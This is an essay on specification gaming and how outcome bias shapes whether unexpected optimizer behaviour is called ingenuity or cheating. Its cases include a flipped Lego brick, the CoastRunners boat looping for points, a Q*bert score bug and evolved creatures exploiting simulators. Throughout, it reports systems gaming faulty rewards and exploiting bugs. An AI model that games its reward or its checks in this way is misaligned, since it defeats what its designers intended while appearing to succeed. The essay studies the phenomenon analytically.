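# Ingenuity or cheating: how results shape the names given to unexpected AI behaviour

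## The basic terms: specification gaming, creativity and judging by results

The builders of many AI systems write a way of scoring results rather than the steps to follow. A search then tries many behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. Nobody planned some of the behaviours it keeps, and people variously call these creative solutions, shortcuts, tricks, exploits or cheats.

The same behaviour can be described as a clever solution or as a cheat. In 2017, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego brick on a blue one, and the arm earned points for getting the underside of the red brick high off the table. It turned the red brick upside down, which put the underside on top. This can be called clever because gripping and lifting a brick is hard and the search found a much easier way to earn the points, or cheating because the arm never put the red brick on the blue one.

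Both versions describe the motion correctly, but one judges it by the score and the other by the tower. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay for the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses both kinds of language for such behaviour. It refers to the ingenuity of algorithms and, a few lines later, to an agent exploiting a loophole.

### Optimizers and specifications

An *optimizer* is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Two kinds appear often in the literature on unexpected behaviour.

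One is reinforcement learning. A program, usually called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward in future. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the paper behind the Lego brick, write the goal as making this quantity as large as possible:

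$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the agent, $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $u_t$ for the agent's action at that step, and $r$ for the reward. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many runs. The formula has no term for what the researchers hope to see, so their hopes can affect the agent only through $r$ and through the simulated world that determines which state follows which action.

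The other kind is digital evolution. A program keeps a population of digital genomes and copies those that score higher on a *fitness function*, making small random changes to the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls. Selection then favours the controllers that take the robot farthest, however they do it.

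The *specification* is everything that determines what counts as success: the reward or fitness function, the rules, and the environment in which the system trains or is tested. A bug in the physics simulator is part of the specification even if nobody knows about it, because it affects which behaviours score well. Krakovna and colleagues trace many surprises to assumptions about details like this, which never occurred to the designer.

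A strong search often finds a route its designer did not think of, partly because the designer pictures only a few routes and the score does not distinguish those from the rest. According to Lehman and colleagues, experimenters tend to overestimate how well a simple measure captures the quality they have in mind, and a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the real goal. Reading the specification carefully helps less than one might expect, since for many programs nobody can know the outcome without running them. Given a slightly faulty reward, a weak algorithm may miss an intricate solution that exploits the flaw and end up close to what the designer wanted, while a very good one finds it. A reward can therefore look sound for a long time because nobody has searched it hard.

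### The Lego brick, step by step

The agent controlled nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and had 7.5 simulated seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The simplest reward gives 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. That reward is hard to game, but random movement almost never stacks two bricks, and agents trained on it from the ordinary starting position learned nothing. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a technique known as reward shaping. In the published version, the agent gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for finishing the stack.

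To reward grasping, researchers have to define it as something a simulator can check. The published test is that the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that only a brick in the arm's grip could be there. The height has to be measured at a particular point on the brick, and at one stage of designing the reward the researchers used the wrong point. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, which is at table level when the brick stands normally. Lifting the brick raises that face, but the agent instead turned the brick over, which raised the face by the height of the brick without any grip.

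The 2017 paper covers this in half a sentence, in a list of "unexpected failure cases". An equally instructive case on the list is an agent that would not stack the brick because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

The 2020 essay simplifies the example by leaving out the other rewards and presenting the height of the bottom face as the agent's reward for the stacking task. In the original paper, that height was one faulty component of a reward still being designed. The essay also adds a useful account of what a proper specification would need. Besides the height of the bottom face, it would have to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. If a condition is left out, some unwanted arrangement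 of bricks may qualify.

### What the two labels mean

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective but does not achieve the outcome the designer intended. Their everyday example is a student who gets full marks on homework by copying from a classmate. *Reward hacking* means nearly the same thing, but people use it mostly for systems trained on or scored by a reward or a test. An *exploit* is an unplanned way to get a high score that the person using the word regards as illegitimate.

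Under psychologists' *standard definition* of creativity, something is creative if it is both original and effective. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the article on this definition remains the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. Lehman and colleagues adopt the definition for digital evolution, and say they do so to avoid a philosophical quagmire. The definition sets no conditions on motives or fair play, and Lehman and colleagues point out that people readily credit lawyers with creativity for finding loopholes.

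Whether flipping the brick counts as creative under this definition depends on a choice that the definition leaves open. The flip was original, at least to the people running the experiment. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, argues that effectiveness only makes sense relative to a norm, meaning somebody's goals, criteria or values. The flip was effective, and therefore creative, if the norm is the reward, but useless, and therefore not creative, if the norm is the researchers' wish for a tower.

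The definition of specification gaming has the same structure, except that it specifies the norm, which is the intended outcome. Both definitions therefore include the result. Suppose the researchers had wanted the brick upside down, perhaps to inspect its underside. The same motion from the same training run would then have been an original and effective solution, and nobody could have described it as specification gaming.

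Colin notes that it is also unclear who should judge creativity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi held that Van Gogh's creativity began only after his death, when enough art experts decided that his paintings had something important to contribute. On that view, the label can change without any change in the paintings. Colin expects experimental psychologists to find this close to insane, and contrasts it with the case of Betty, a New Caledonian crow who made a tool to get at food. Researchers judged her creative by her own history and purposes, without a panel of experts.

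### Judging by results

If the words depend on results, it helps to know what psychologists and philosophers have found about people who judge by results. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) gives an ordinary example in which a surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies.

*Outcome bias* is rating a decision or action by how it turned out, when what was known at the time is held the same. Someone shows outcome bias if they think worse of a surgeon's decision because the patient died, but would have approved of it on the same evidence had the patient lived. The condition about knowledge matters because a judge who does not know what the surgeon knew may sensibly take the death as a clue that the odds were poor, as Baron and Hershey (1988) note in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In their experiments they therefore gave the judges all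 the relevant information that the decision maker had, so that the outcome could add nothing about the quality of the choice.

*Hindsight bias* is overestimating, once the result is known, how predictable it was. In the surgical case, it is the feeling that anyone could have seen the death coming. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a doctor on trial for missing a tumour in an X-ray that looks normal to the naked eye. A second doctor, who has a later X-ray with the tumour plainly visible, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The paper separates three levels of the bias: misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one knew it would. It is proper to use the later X-ray to treat the patient now, but an error to use it to judge a doctor who did not have it.

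Two of their findings apply to anecdotes about AI. A better story produces a stronger bias, and a surprising result can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The Lego flip fits the second finding well. It is baffling until somebody mentions the bottom face, and after that it is hard to see how anyone could have missed it. Lehman and colleagues anticipated this reaction to their collection and asked readers to give the original experimenters some leeway.

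*Moral luck* names a puzzle, while the other two terms name biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) illustrates it with two otherwise careful drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the road ahead. Most people blame that driver more, even though neither driver controlled where the child was. Yet most people also accept what the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things under their control. These views conflict, and philosophers disagree about how to resolve the conflict. Baron and Hershey take it as settled that the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of a decision, but philosophers still dispute whether it is irrelevant to blame.

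### The system and its designer

When an optimizer does something unexpected, people can judge the behaviour as ingenious or as a cheat, and they can judge the person who wrote the specification as unlucky or careless. Retellings tend to merge these two judgements. Outcome bias affects how people rate the system's action, while hindsight bias affects whether they think the designer should have foreseen it. Knowing the result can distort one judgement without distorting the other, and Blank and colleagues found that the two biases worked independently in a survey about the 2012 Olympics.

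In one episode from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, people disagreed about whether a search algorithm or the physics model it relied on was at fault. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the physicists' own energy model served as the fitness function. The search returned arrangements with very low energy, in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case.

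Krakovna and colleagues agree with Punch's team about the Lego brick, attributing such behaviour to a faulty specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That makes "cheat" an odd word for the flip. A student who copies homework knows what homework is for, but nothing in the arm's input indicated that somebody wanted a tower. The input consisted of joint angles and velocities, the positions and orientations of the two bricks, and some distances.

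Moral luck affects the designer as well. Two teams could make the same mistake about the bottom face and get different results. If one team's algorithm is too weak to discover the flip, it may learn to stack with the help of the other rewards. The other team's stronger algorithm turns the brick upside down, and only that team has an embarrassing result to report.

Comparisons of this sort are the cleanest way to find out what a label depends on. A *matched pair* is two behaviours that arose in the same way and differ mainly in whether the result was welcome. The two drivers are a matched pair from ethics. Pairs of AI behaviours are seldom so closely matched. Krakovna and colleagues put the Lego flip on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go define a win exactly,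 while the faulty reward did not define a stack. Even rough pairs can still be used to ask whether the label depends on the result when the behaviour is the same. If it does, the next question is whether that is a mistake or the correct use of words that were always about results.

The pairs that people can compare also depend on which stories somebody chose to write down. Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, all of gaming. The upside-down brick took up half a sentence in a robotics paper and later became the opening example of an essay written for a wide audience, which left out the arm that stacked its bricks 955 times in 1,000. How such choices affect the general picture of optimizers is a separate question from whether any single label is fair.

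## Breakout, CoastRunners and Q*bert: three unexpected ways to a high score

Three video-game experiments from 2015, 2016 and 2018 can be compared more closely than the Lego flip and Move 37. In each, researchers trained a program on the game's own score, and the program found a way to score that surprised them. Commentators admired the first result, treated the second as a warning and disagreed about the third.

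### Breakout

In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks near the top. The player earns points for the bricks the ball knocks out and loses a life each time the ball gets past the paddle. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, February 2015) presented DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned Breakout and 48 other Atari games using the same design and settings for each. DQN received recent screen images, the score and a set of joystick actions, but not the rules, and it had to discover what each action did.

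For each available action, DQN estimates the future points that would follow if it played as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the way of playing from then on and $r$ the points at each step. Mnih and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.99, so a point a hundred steps away still counted for about 37% of an immediate one, and a plan that scored late could still be worthwhile. So that the same settings would work across games, they also counted every gain as 1 during training, however many points the game gave. In Breakout the program was therefore learning to remove bricks, regardless of how many points each was worth.

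After enough practice, the Breakout agent dug a gap at the side of the wall and sent the ball through it. Behind the wall, the ball bounces between the bricks and the top of the screen, knocking out many bricks without the paddle. Mnih and colleagues plotted the agent's estimate of future reward during one game. It was about 17 while the ball was hitting the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 once the ball was behind the wall. The estimate rose before the points arrived, which is decent evidence that the network had learned the value of a gap and had not just stumbled through one.

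People who wrote about the tunnel admired it. Mnih and colleagues called it "the optimal strategy" and cited it as an example of fairly long-term play. Two of them, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), counted it among DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in *From Pixels to Actions*. Jacobson (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, for the American broadcaster PBS, that the research team hadn't thought of tunnelling. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called the strategy innovative and "very clever" in Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*. He wrote that the experts in the room applauded when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, showed it at a conference in 2014.

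Koch also quotes Hassabis as saying in that talk that the algorithm "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system that it has found". Hassabis was presenting a success, though the same words could appear in an accident report.

Koch's figure for the size of the success needs a correction. He wrote that DQN outperformed a professional games tester by 1,327 percent. The number almost certainly comes from the scale that Mnih and colleagues used, on which random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

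$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On that scale, 1,327% means DQN's lead over random play was about thirteen times the tester's. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had trained on about 38 days of play.

The tunnel's originality is also doubtful. Getting the ball through a gap in the wall is the "breakout" of the game's title, and Arcade History's *Super Breakout*, a page on a later version of the game, advises human players to aim for the left or right corner. CinemaBlend's *Google's DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Taught Itself To Play Breakout* says the program discovered the trick after 600 games and that people pick it up in far fewer. The tunnel, the most admired of the three routes, was therefore the least original. It was new to the program and apparently to the team, but anyone who had played a lot of Breakout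 already knew it.

### CoastRunners

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published on 21 December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a boat in the game CoastRunners that did not race. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing a boat race quickly and preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games.

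In CoastRunners, the agent found an isolated lagoon containing three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed so that each target had reappeared when the boat returned. Along the way it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than a boat can reach by completing the course in the normal way.

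Krakovna and colleagues explain the loop as a case of reward shaping, the technique from the Lego experiment, gone wrong. The danger of paying for intermediate steps is that collecting the payments becomes more profitable than reaching the goal. There is a known way to rule this out, which is to make the payments "potential-based". The designer gives every state $s$ a fixed value $\Phi(s)$, for instance the distance a boat has covered along the course, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Added up along any path, almost everything cancels:

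$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends on where the path starts and on where and when it ends, but not on the route. Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, a boat that circles back to its starting point collects nothing. The CoastRunners targets, however, give points again on every lap. If the course had, hypothetically, 60 targets of equal value, a boat that did 20 laps of the lagoon, hitting three targets on each, would score as much as a boat that hit all 60, and it would be ahead from the 21st lap.

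Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was given" this shaping reward, which suggests that somebody added it to help the agent learn. According to OpenAI, the targets were how the game keeps score, and the researchers adopted that score without noticing that a boat could score highly without racing. The reward is mathematically the same in both accounts, but the researchers' mistake is different. Human players face the same targets and still race, because they know from other games what a race is for. Clark and Amodei wanted agents to learn some of that background, either from human demonstrations and feedback or by training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward. They pointed out that the last approach could also fail, because an agent used to games in which leaving the road does little harm might carry that lesson into a setting where it does a lot.

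They mostly blame the reward, which they call faulty and misspecified. They describe the behaviour as "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but also as a sign of a problem that could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere. Only one verb puts any blame on the agent, when they write that the reward encourages it to "subvert its environment".

Retellings were harsher. Net Literacy's *From OpenAI Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), an entry on a site that curates AI resources, reports that the agent beat humans by 20% "when it cheated". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures, files the boat under system safety and failures and lists it as post-deployment, although OpenAI found the problem while training an agent for an internal benchmark. A teaching case, Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), still uses the boat to introduce specification gaming, which it defines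 as AI systems exploiting reward designs in unintended ways. This definition omits the condition that the intended outcome goes unmet, so it would also cover the Breakout tunnel.

### Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, another Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube by landing on it, while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics* (February 2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg tested an evolution strategy, a kind of digital evolution that dates from the 1970s, on Q\*bert and seven other games. The method starts with one neural network of about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It makes 798 copies with small random changes, lets each copy play, ranks them by score, moves the original towards a weighted average of the best 50, and repeats.

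The target was again the game's score, but it differed from DeepMind's in two ways that mattered for what followed. Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so nothing that happened after a death could count in its favour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the episode going, to allow strategies that span several lives, and they left large rewards at their full size.

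In Q*bert, the evolution strategy found two solutions that Chrabaszcz and colleagues call "particularly interesting". In one, the agent collects some points, then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, and the cycle repeats. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later gave a different explanation in their anecdote collection: a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The difference affects what to call the behaviour, because the agent followed the rules of the game on the first account but exploited a bug on the second. The 2018 paper does not settle the matter, since its list of contributions mentions "bugs" in one game but its description of the behaviour identifies only one bug.

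The other solution clearly involves a bug that nobody seems to have known about before. The agent completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The second round never starts, and the platforms blink while the score climbs to nearly a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happens. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was about 24,000, and the game's counter rolls over after 99,999, so the screen could not have shown the new record.

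The bug was also hard to trigger. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same trained network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, and 22 of those runs ended with a low score. The 30 runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what you would expect if the other eight scored near a million. The team's other two five-hour training runs on Q\*bert averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Neither comes near the old record, so the Freiburg team set a new one only if the points from the bug count.

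"Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari" counts the points from the Q*bert bug and is open about their source. The results table lists the Q*bert score of 263,242 alongside the scores for the other games, and a later section explains the bug and reports the 22 low runs. The list of contributions presents the bug as a strength of the method, which finds "novel solutions that exploit the game design" and reaches unprecedented scores. This fits the paper's purpose, which was to show that a very simple old algorithm could compete with a newer one from OpenAI on a standard benchmark that measures only points.

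Journalists described the Q\*bert results in their own words. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* calls the agent's method a novel way to win in its headline and a loophole in its first sentence. It quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, saying that this "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the code of the Atari port. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) calls the same two solutions "underhanded tricks" and a reminder that people may need to limit the strategies open to AI systems. Its summary says that planned suicide let the program progress through the game, but the agent stayed on one level and never finished it.

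### Whether only the welcome differs

Neither of the obvious technical differences, the training method and the presence of a bug, separates the cases seen as clever from those seen as cheating. The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug also learned to knock a hole in the side of the Breakout wall. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared that hole to the best strategies from reinforcement learning. CoastRunners drew the warning even though, as far as anyone has reported, the game ran as its makers wrote it. Q\*bert malfunctioned, and the researchers who found the bug announced unprecedented scores.

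A high score seems necessary for unexpected behaviour to be called either ingenuity or cheating. In the game Seaquest, the Freiburg agent learned to dive to the bottom of the sea and fire left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Nobody planned this odd way of playing, but it earned few points, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues simply called it sub-optimal.

There is a reasonable case that Breakout and CoastRunners differ only in how people felt about the result. Both agents were trained by reinforcement learning on a game's score, and both beat human players by settling into a pattern that kept scoring points without the usual play, with the ball staying behind the wall in Breakout and the boat staying in the lagoon in CoastRunners. Hassabis said his own system exploits a weakness, which is roughly what OpenAI said of the boat. But the above-human score was announced as a triumph for Breakout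 and as a symptom of a problem for CoastRunners.

The reply is that the designers' aim was met in Breakout and missed in CoastRunners. DeepMind wanted points in Breakout, and a player gets points there by clearing bricks, which the tunnel does very efficiently. OpenAI wanted to measure racing, but the boat did not race. This difference does not depend on anyone's feelings, because a stranger who knew the two aims and watched the two recordings could tell which agent had done what its designers wanted, without hearing the applause or reading the warning. Nor did the OpenAI researchers invent their aim after seeing the loop, since they had already placed the game in a set of racing games.

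The scoring rules differ too, and anyone could have checked this before training began. A brick in Breakout gives points once and then disappears. The points a player has earned from a wall depend only on which bricks are missing, much as the total of potential-based rewards depends only on where a path begins and ends. A player therefore can't keep earning points by repeating a loop without clearing more of the wall. In CoastRunners this is possible because the targets come back. The reply seems right that this pair was never closely matched and that "only the welcome differs" is false here.

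The claim holds only for the agents. Like the Lego arm, neither had access to its designers' aim, and each used its score in the same kind of way. Praising one as far-sighted and accusing the other of cheating reflects a difference in the games and the designers' purposes, not in the agents.

The reply also assumes that there is only one aim, but the aim can change while the game stays the same. Krakovna and colleagues note that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. If DeepMind had included CoastRunners among its 49 games, it would have reported the lagoon strategy as a score at 120% of the human average. If somebody instead used Breakout to train a paddle to return fast balls, the tunnel would be a textbook case of specification gaming, because it keeps the ball away from the paddle for long stretches. Whether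 it is a mistake for a label to change with the purpose in this way is a general question that these games cannot settle.

The people describing the Q\*bert case had different purposes, though the behaviour and its result were the same. The Freiburg researchers wanted points and got them. Davis judged the bug as someone who had helped build the original game and knew how it ought to behave. MIT Technology Review's word "cheating" makes sense only if the aim was a fair contest between programs and people. The headline is about beating "us", but Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their algorithm only with another algorithm, and their table of results contains no human scores.

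## Digital evolution: anecdotes sorted into cheats and legitimate solutions

Lehman and colleagues put the Q\*bert story under "unintended debugging", one of four categories in their collection of 32 anecdotes about digital evolution. Whoever happens to write about an unexpected behaviour usually names it. Here one group of researchers sorted all the cases, many from their own laboratories, and often explained what they had hoped to see, so the collection is a good place to look for similar behaviours that ended up under different headings.

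### How the collection came about

The organizers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The paper appeared online in March 2018, and Lehman and colleagues published a version with 53 authors in the journal *Artificial Life* in May 2020. Most of the stories therefore come from people who took part in the experiments, which is an advantage over the retellings of CoastRunners.

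The authors also wanted written, checked stories to show that evolution is creative in any medium, because critics often tell them that digital evolution is "only a simulation" and so cannot inform biology. People with that aim are likely to use the word "creative" generously.

The stories "roughly clustered" into four categories when the authors reviewed them:

- Misspecified fitness functions: the score rewards something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
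- Unintended debugging: the search makes use of a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about.
- Exceeded expectations: the search finds a solution that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues call these "legitimate solutions".
- Convergence with biology: the result resembles something in nature.

These categories overlap. A solution can exploit a misspecified score and also exceed expectations, because the first depends on the experimenter's aim and the second on the experimenter's beliefs. It can also use a bug and resemble something in nature. Whoever sorts the anecdotes has to choose a heading for such cases.

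### Falling over and walking on elbows

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Their bodies and the small neural networks that moved their joints evolved together. On simulated land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

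A rough calculation shows why falling pays. Suppose a uniform pole of height $h$ topples about its foot. Its centre of mass ends up $h/2$ to one side, so its average speed in a trial of $T$ seconds is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{h}{2T}$$

A 10-metre pole that fell over would average half a metre per second over ten seconds, and a pole twice as tall would average twice that. Growing taller can take a single change to one block, whereas walking needs several joints to move in coordination. The trick also depends on a short trial, since the same pole would average only 5 centimetres per second over 100 seconds. To fix this, Sims let each creature collapse and settle before he began to reward motion. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project's video, Sims (1994) mentions a set of "bloopers" that show "unexpected methods of cheating", his name for this kind of behaviour.

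The robot that walked on its elbows comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), a paper on making a six-legged robot recover from damage in under two minutes. Before the robot goes into use, a program called MAP-Elites searches a simulation for the fastest gait of each type and stores these gaits in a map. If a leg later breaks, the robot tries promising gaits from the map until one works well enough. A gait's type is defined by the share of time that each of the six feet spends on the ground. Each share can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ types, and the map held about 13,000 gaits.

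The team assumed that nothing could fill the cell in which all six feet stay off the ground the whole time, but the search filled it. In the video, the researchers saw a simulated robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues list the falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions and the elbow walk under legitimate solutions, and it is fairly clear why. Sims wanted creatures that could travel, and a creature that has fallen over can't go any further. The elbow walker does travel, and the map is meant to hold as many ways of travelling as possible in case some stop working.

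Even so, the elbow walk involves the same kind of gap between a measure and what it stands for. Cully and colleagues use foot contact to describe how much each leg takes part in a gait, so a robot walking on its elbows is using its legs but is recorded as using none. Lehman and colleagues describe the cell as requiring the robot to walk without using any of its legs, and by that description the cell is still empty. The walk also qualifies only because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so that the robot's starting position would not count. In Sims's experiment, the creatures gained their speed in the opening moments, and leaving those moments out fixed the problem.

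Both stories contain an imperfect measure, but the imperfection did harm in only one of them. Cully's team used foot contact only to push the search towards variety, and the elbow walk did add variety.

Another creature that turned over got the opposite verdict. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most ended up about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, which was nearly the same mistake as with the upside-down Lego brick and had nearly the same result. The winning creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, which scored almost ten times better. Turning upside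 down was no substitute for the jumping Krcah wanted, and Lehman and colleagues call it "another cheat".

### The gripper and the circuit

An experiment by Ecarlat, Cully and colleagues is a closer match for the elbow walk. It also used MAP-Elites, this time to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Normally the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and they expected the arm to push the box around clumsily.

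The search found a way to pick the box up anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the gripper closer in, and swept it fast across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers open, and they closed firmly around it. The arm could then carry the box to many different places.

Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent, but they mention no bug in their account of the gripper. The researchers had disabled the gripper on purpose, and the fingers gave way when knocked hard enough. The sweep succeeded by the experiment's own score, which counted the places the box could reach. Presumably the researchers wanted to know what an arm could do without grasping, and the sweep defeated that purpose.

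The same behaviour, an arm getting its jammed gripper working by hitting a box with it, would have been one of the best examples in the paper on damaged robots. Cully and colleagues broke or offset the joints of a robot arm in 14 ways and counted it as a success when the arm could still bring its gripper to a bin. As with Breakout and CoastRunners, this story therefore differs from the elbow walk in what the experimenters wanted, not in how the search found its solution.

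The entry on the gripper also includes an older story that does involve a bug. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a target in midair. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long, because the change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The successful networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. The whipping motion was not a cheat, because the bug made the task harder and the networks found a way around it. "Debugging" is a fair name for the result, since it exposed the disabled motor.

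Adrian Thompson's circuit is the reverse case, because it depends on quirks of a machine but is grouped with the legitimate solutions. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections a user can reconfigure. He evolved these connections for 5,000 generations, after which the chip could perfectly tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal.

The circuit worked only at laboratory temperatures and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. When Thompson switched off the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, its performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would not have considered.

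Their introduction to unintended debugging describes searches that exploit flaws in simulations or hardware, which nearly describes this circuit. One difference is that Thompson had asked for something like it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he explains that he let evolution explore beyond conventional design methods and scored each candidate by its performance on a real chip, so the chip's physics was part of the test from the start. He calls the result "highly efficient". *Circuit Shorts* (2021), in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, also tells the story admiringly, noting that the circuit had no clock and no external components.

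An engineer who needed a thousand tone detectors would see the circuit differently, since a design that works on one chip in one room is useless for manufacturing. For that purpose, the fitness function should also have required the circuit to work on other chips and at other temperatures, and the search exploited both omissions. Lehman and colleagues could have described the circuit as a case of misspecification without changing any of the facts.

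### Solutions that looked too good

In one anecdote, the label changed while the researchers were still investigating. Babak Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a system that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer passes on one of several input signals, and additional address inputs determine which one. A small version with two address inputs and four signals has only $2^6 = 64$ possible input combinations, so a computer can check a proposed solution on all of them.

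EC-Star evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected an exploit and ran one of these solutions on every possible case, expecting to find a bug in how they had calculated fitness. It got every case right, which confused them. They then went through the code and found that the solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluates its rules.

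If an engine tries its rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies, later rules can save a lot of space by leaving out any condition that earlier rules have already dealt with. Someone who reads each rule on its own will think that conditions are missing. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution had offloaded some of its work into these implicit conditions, and they compare this to Thompson's circuit.

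The rules did not change between the suspicion and the praise. The experimenters learned that the rules were correct, which was a good reason to change the label. Checking could settle the matter because a multiplexer's specification gives the right output for every combination of inputs, so the experimenters had no unstated wish that the solution could violate. The rules still depend somewhat on the engine, and might fail on one that applies them in a different order.

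Robert Feldt had a similar suspicion but reached the opposite conclusion. In 1997 he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches the plane. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Some forces were so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot, which gave the solution a perfect score.

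Hodjat and Feldt each distrusted a result because it was better than they thought possible, so they looked for the cause and based their labels on what they found. A label given to a result that nobody thinks to check has no such basis, and Hodjat might never have run the full test on a solution of the expected size.

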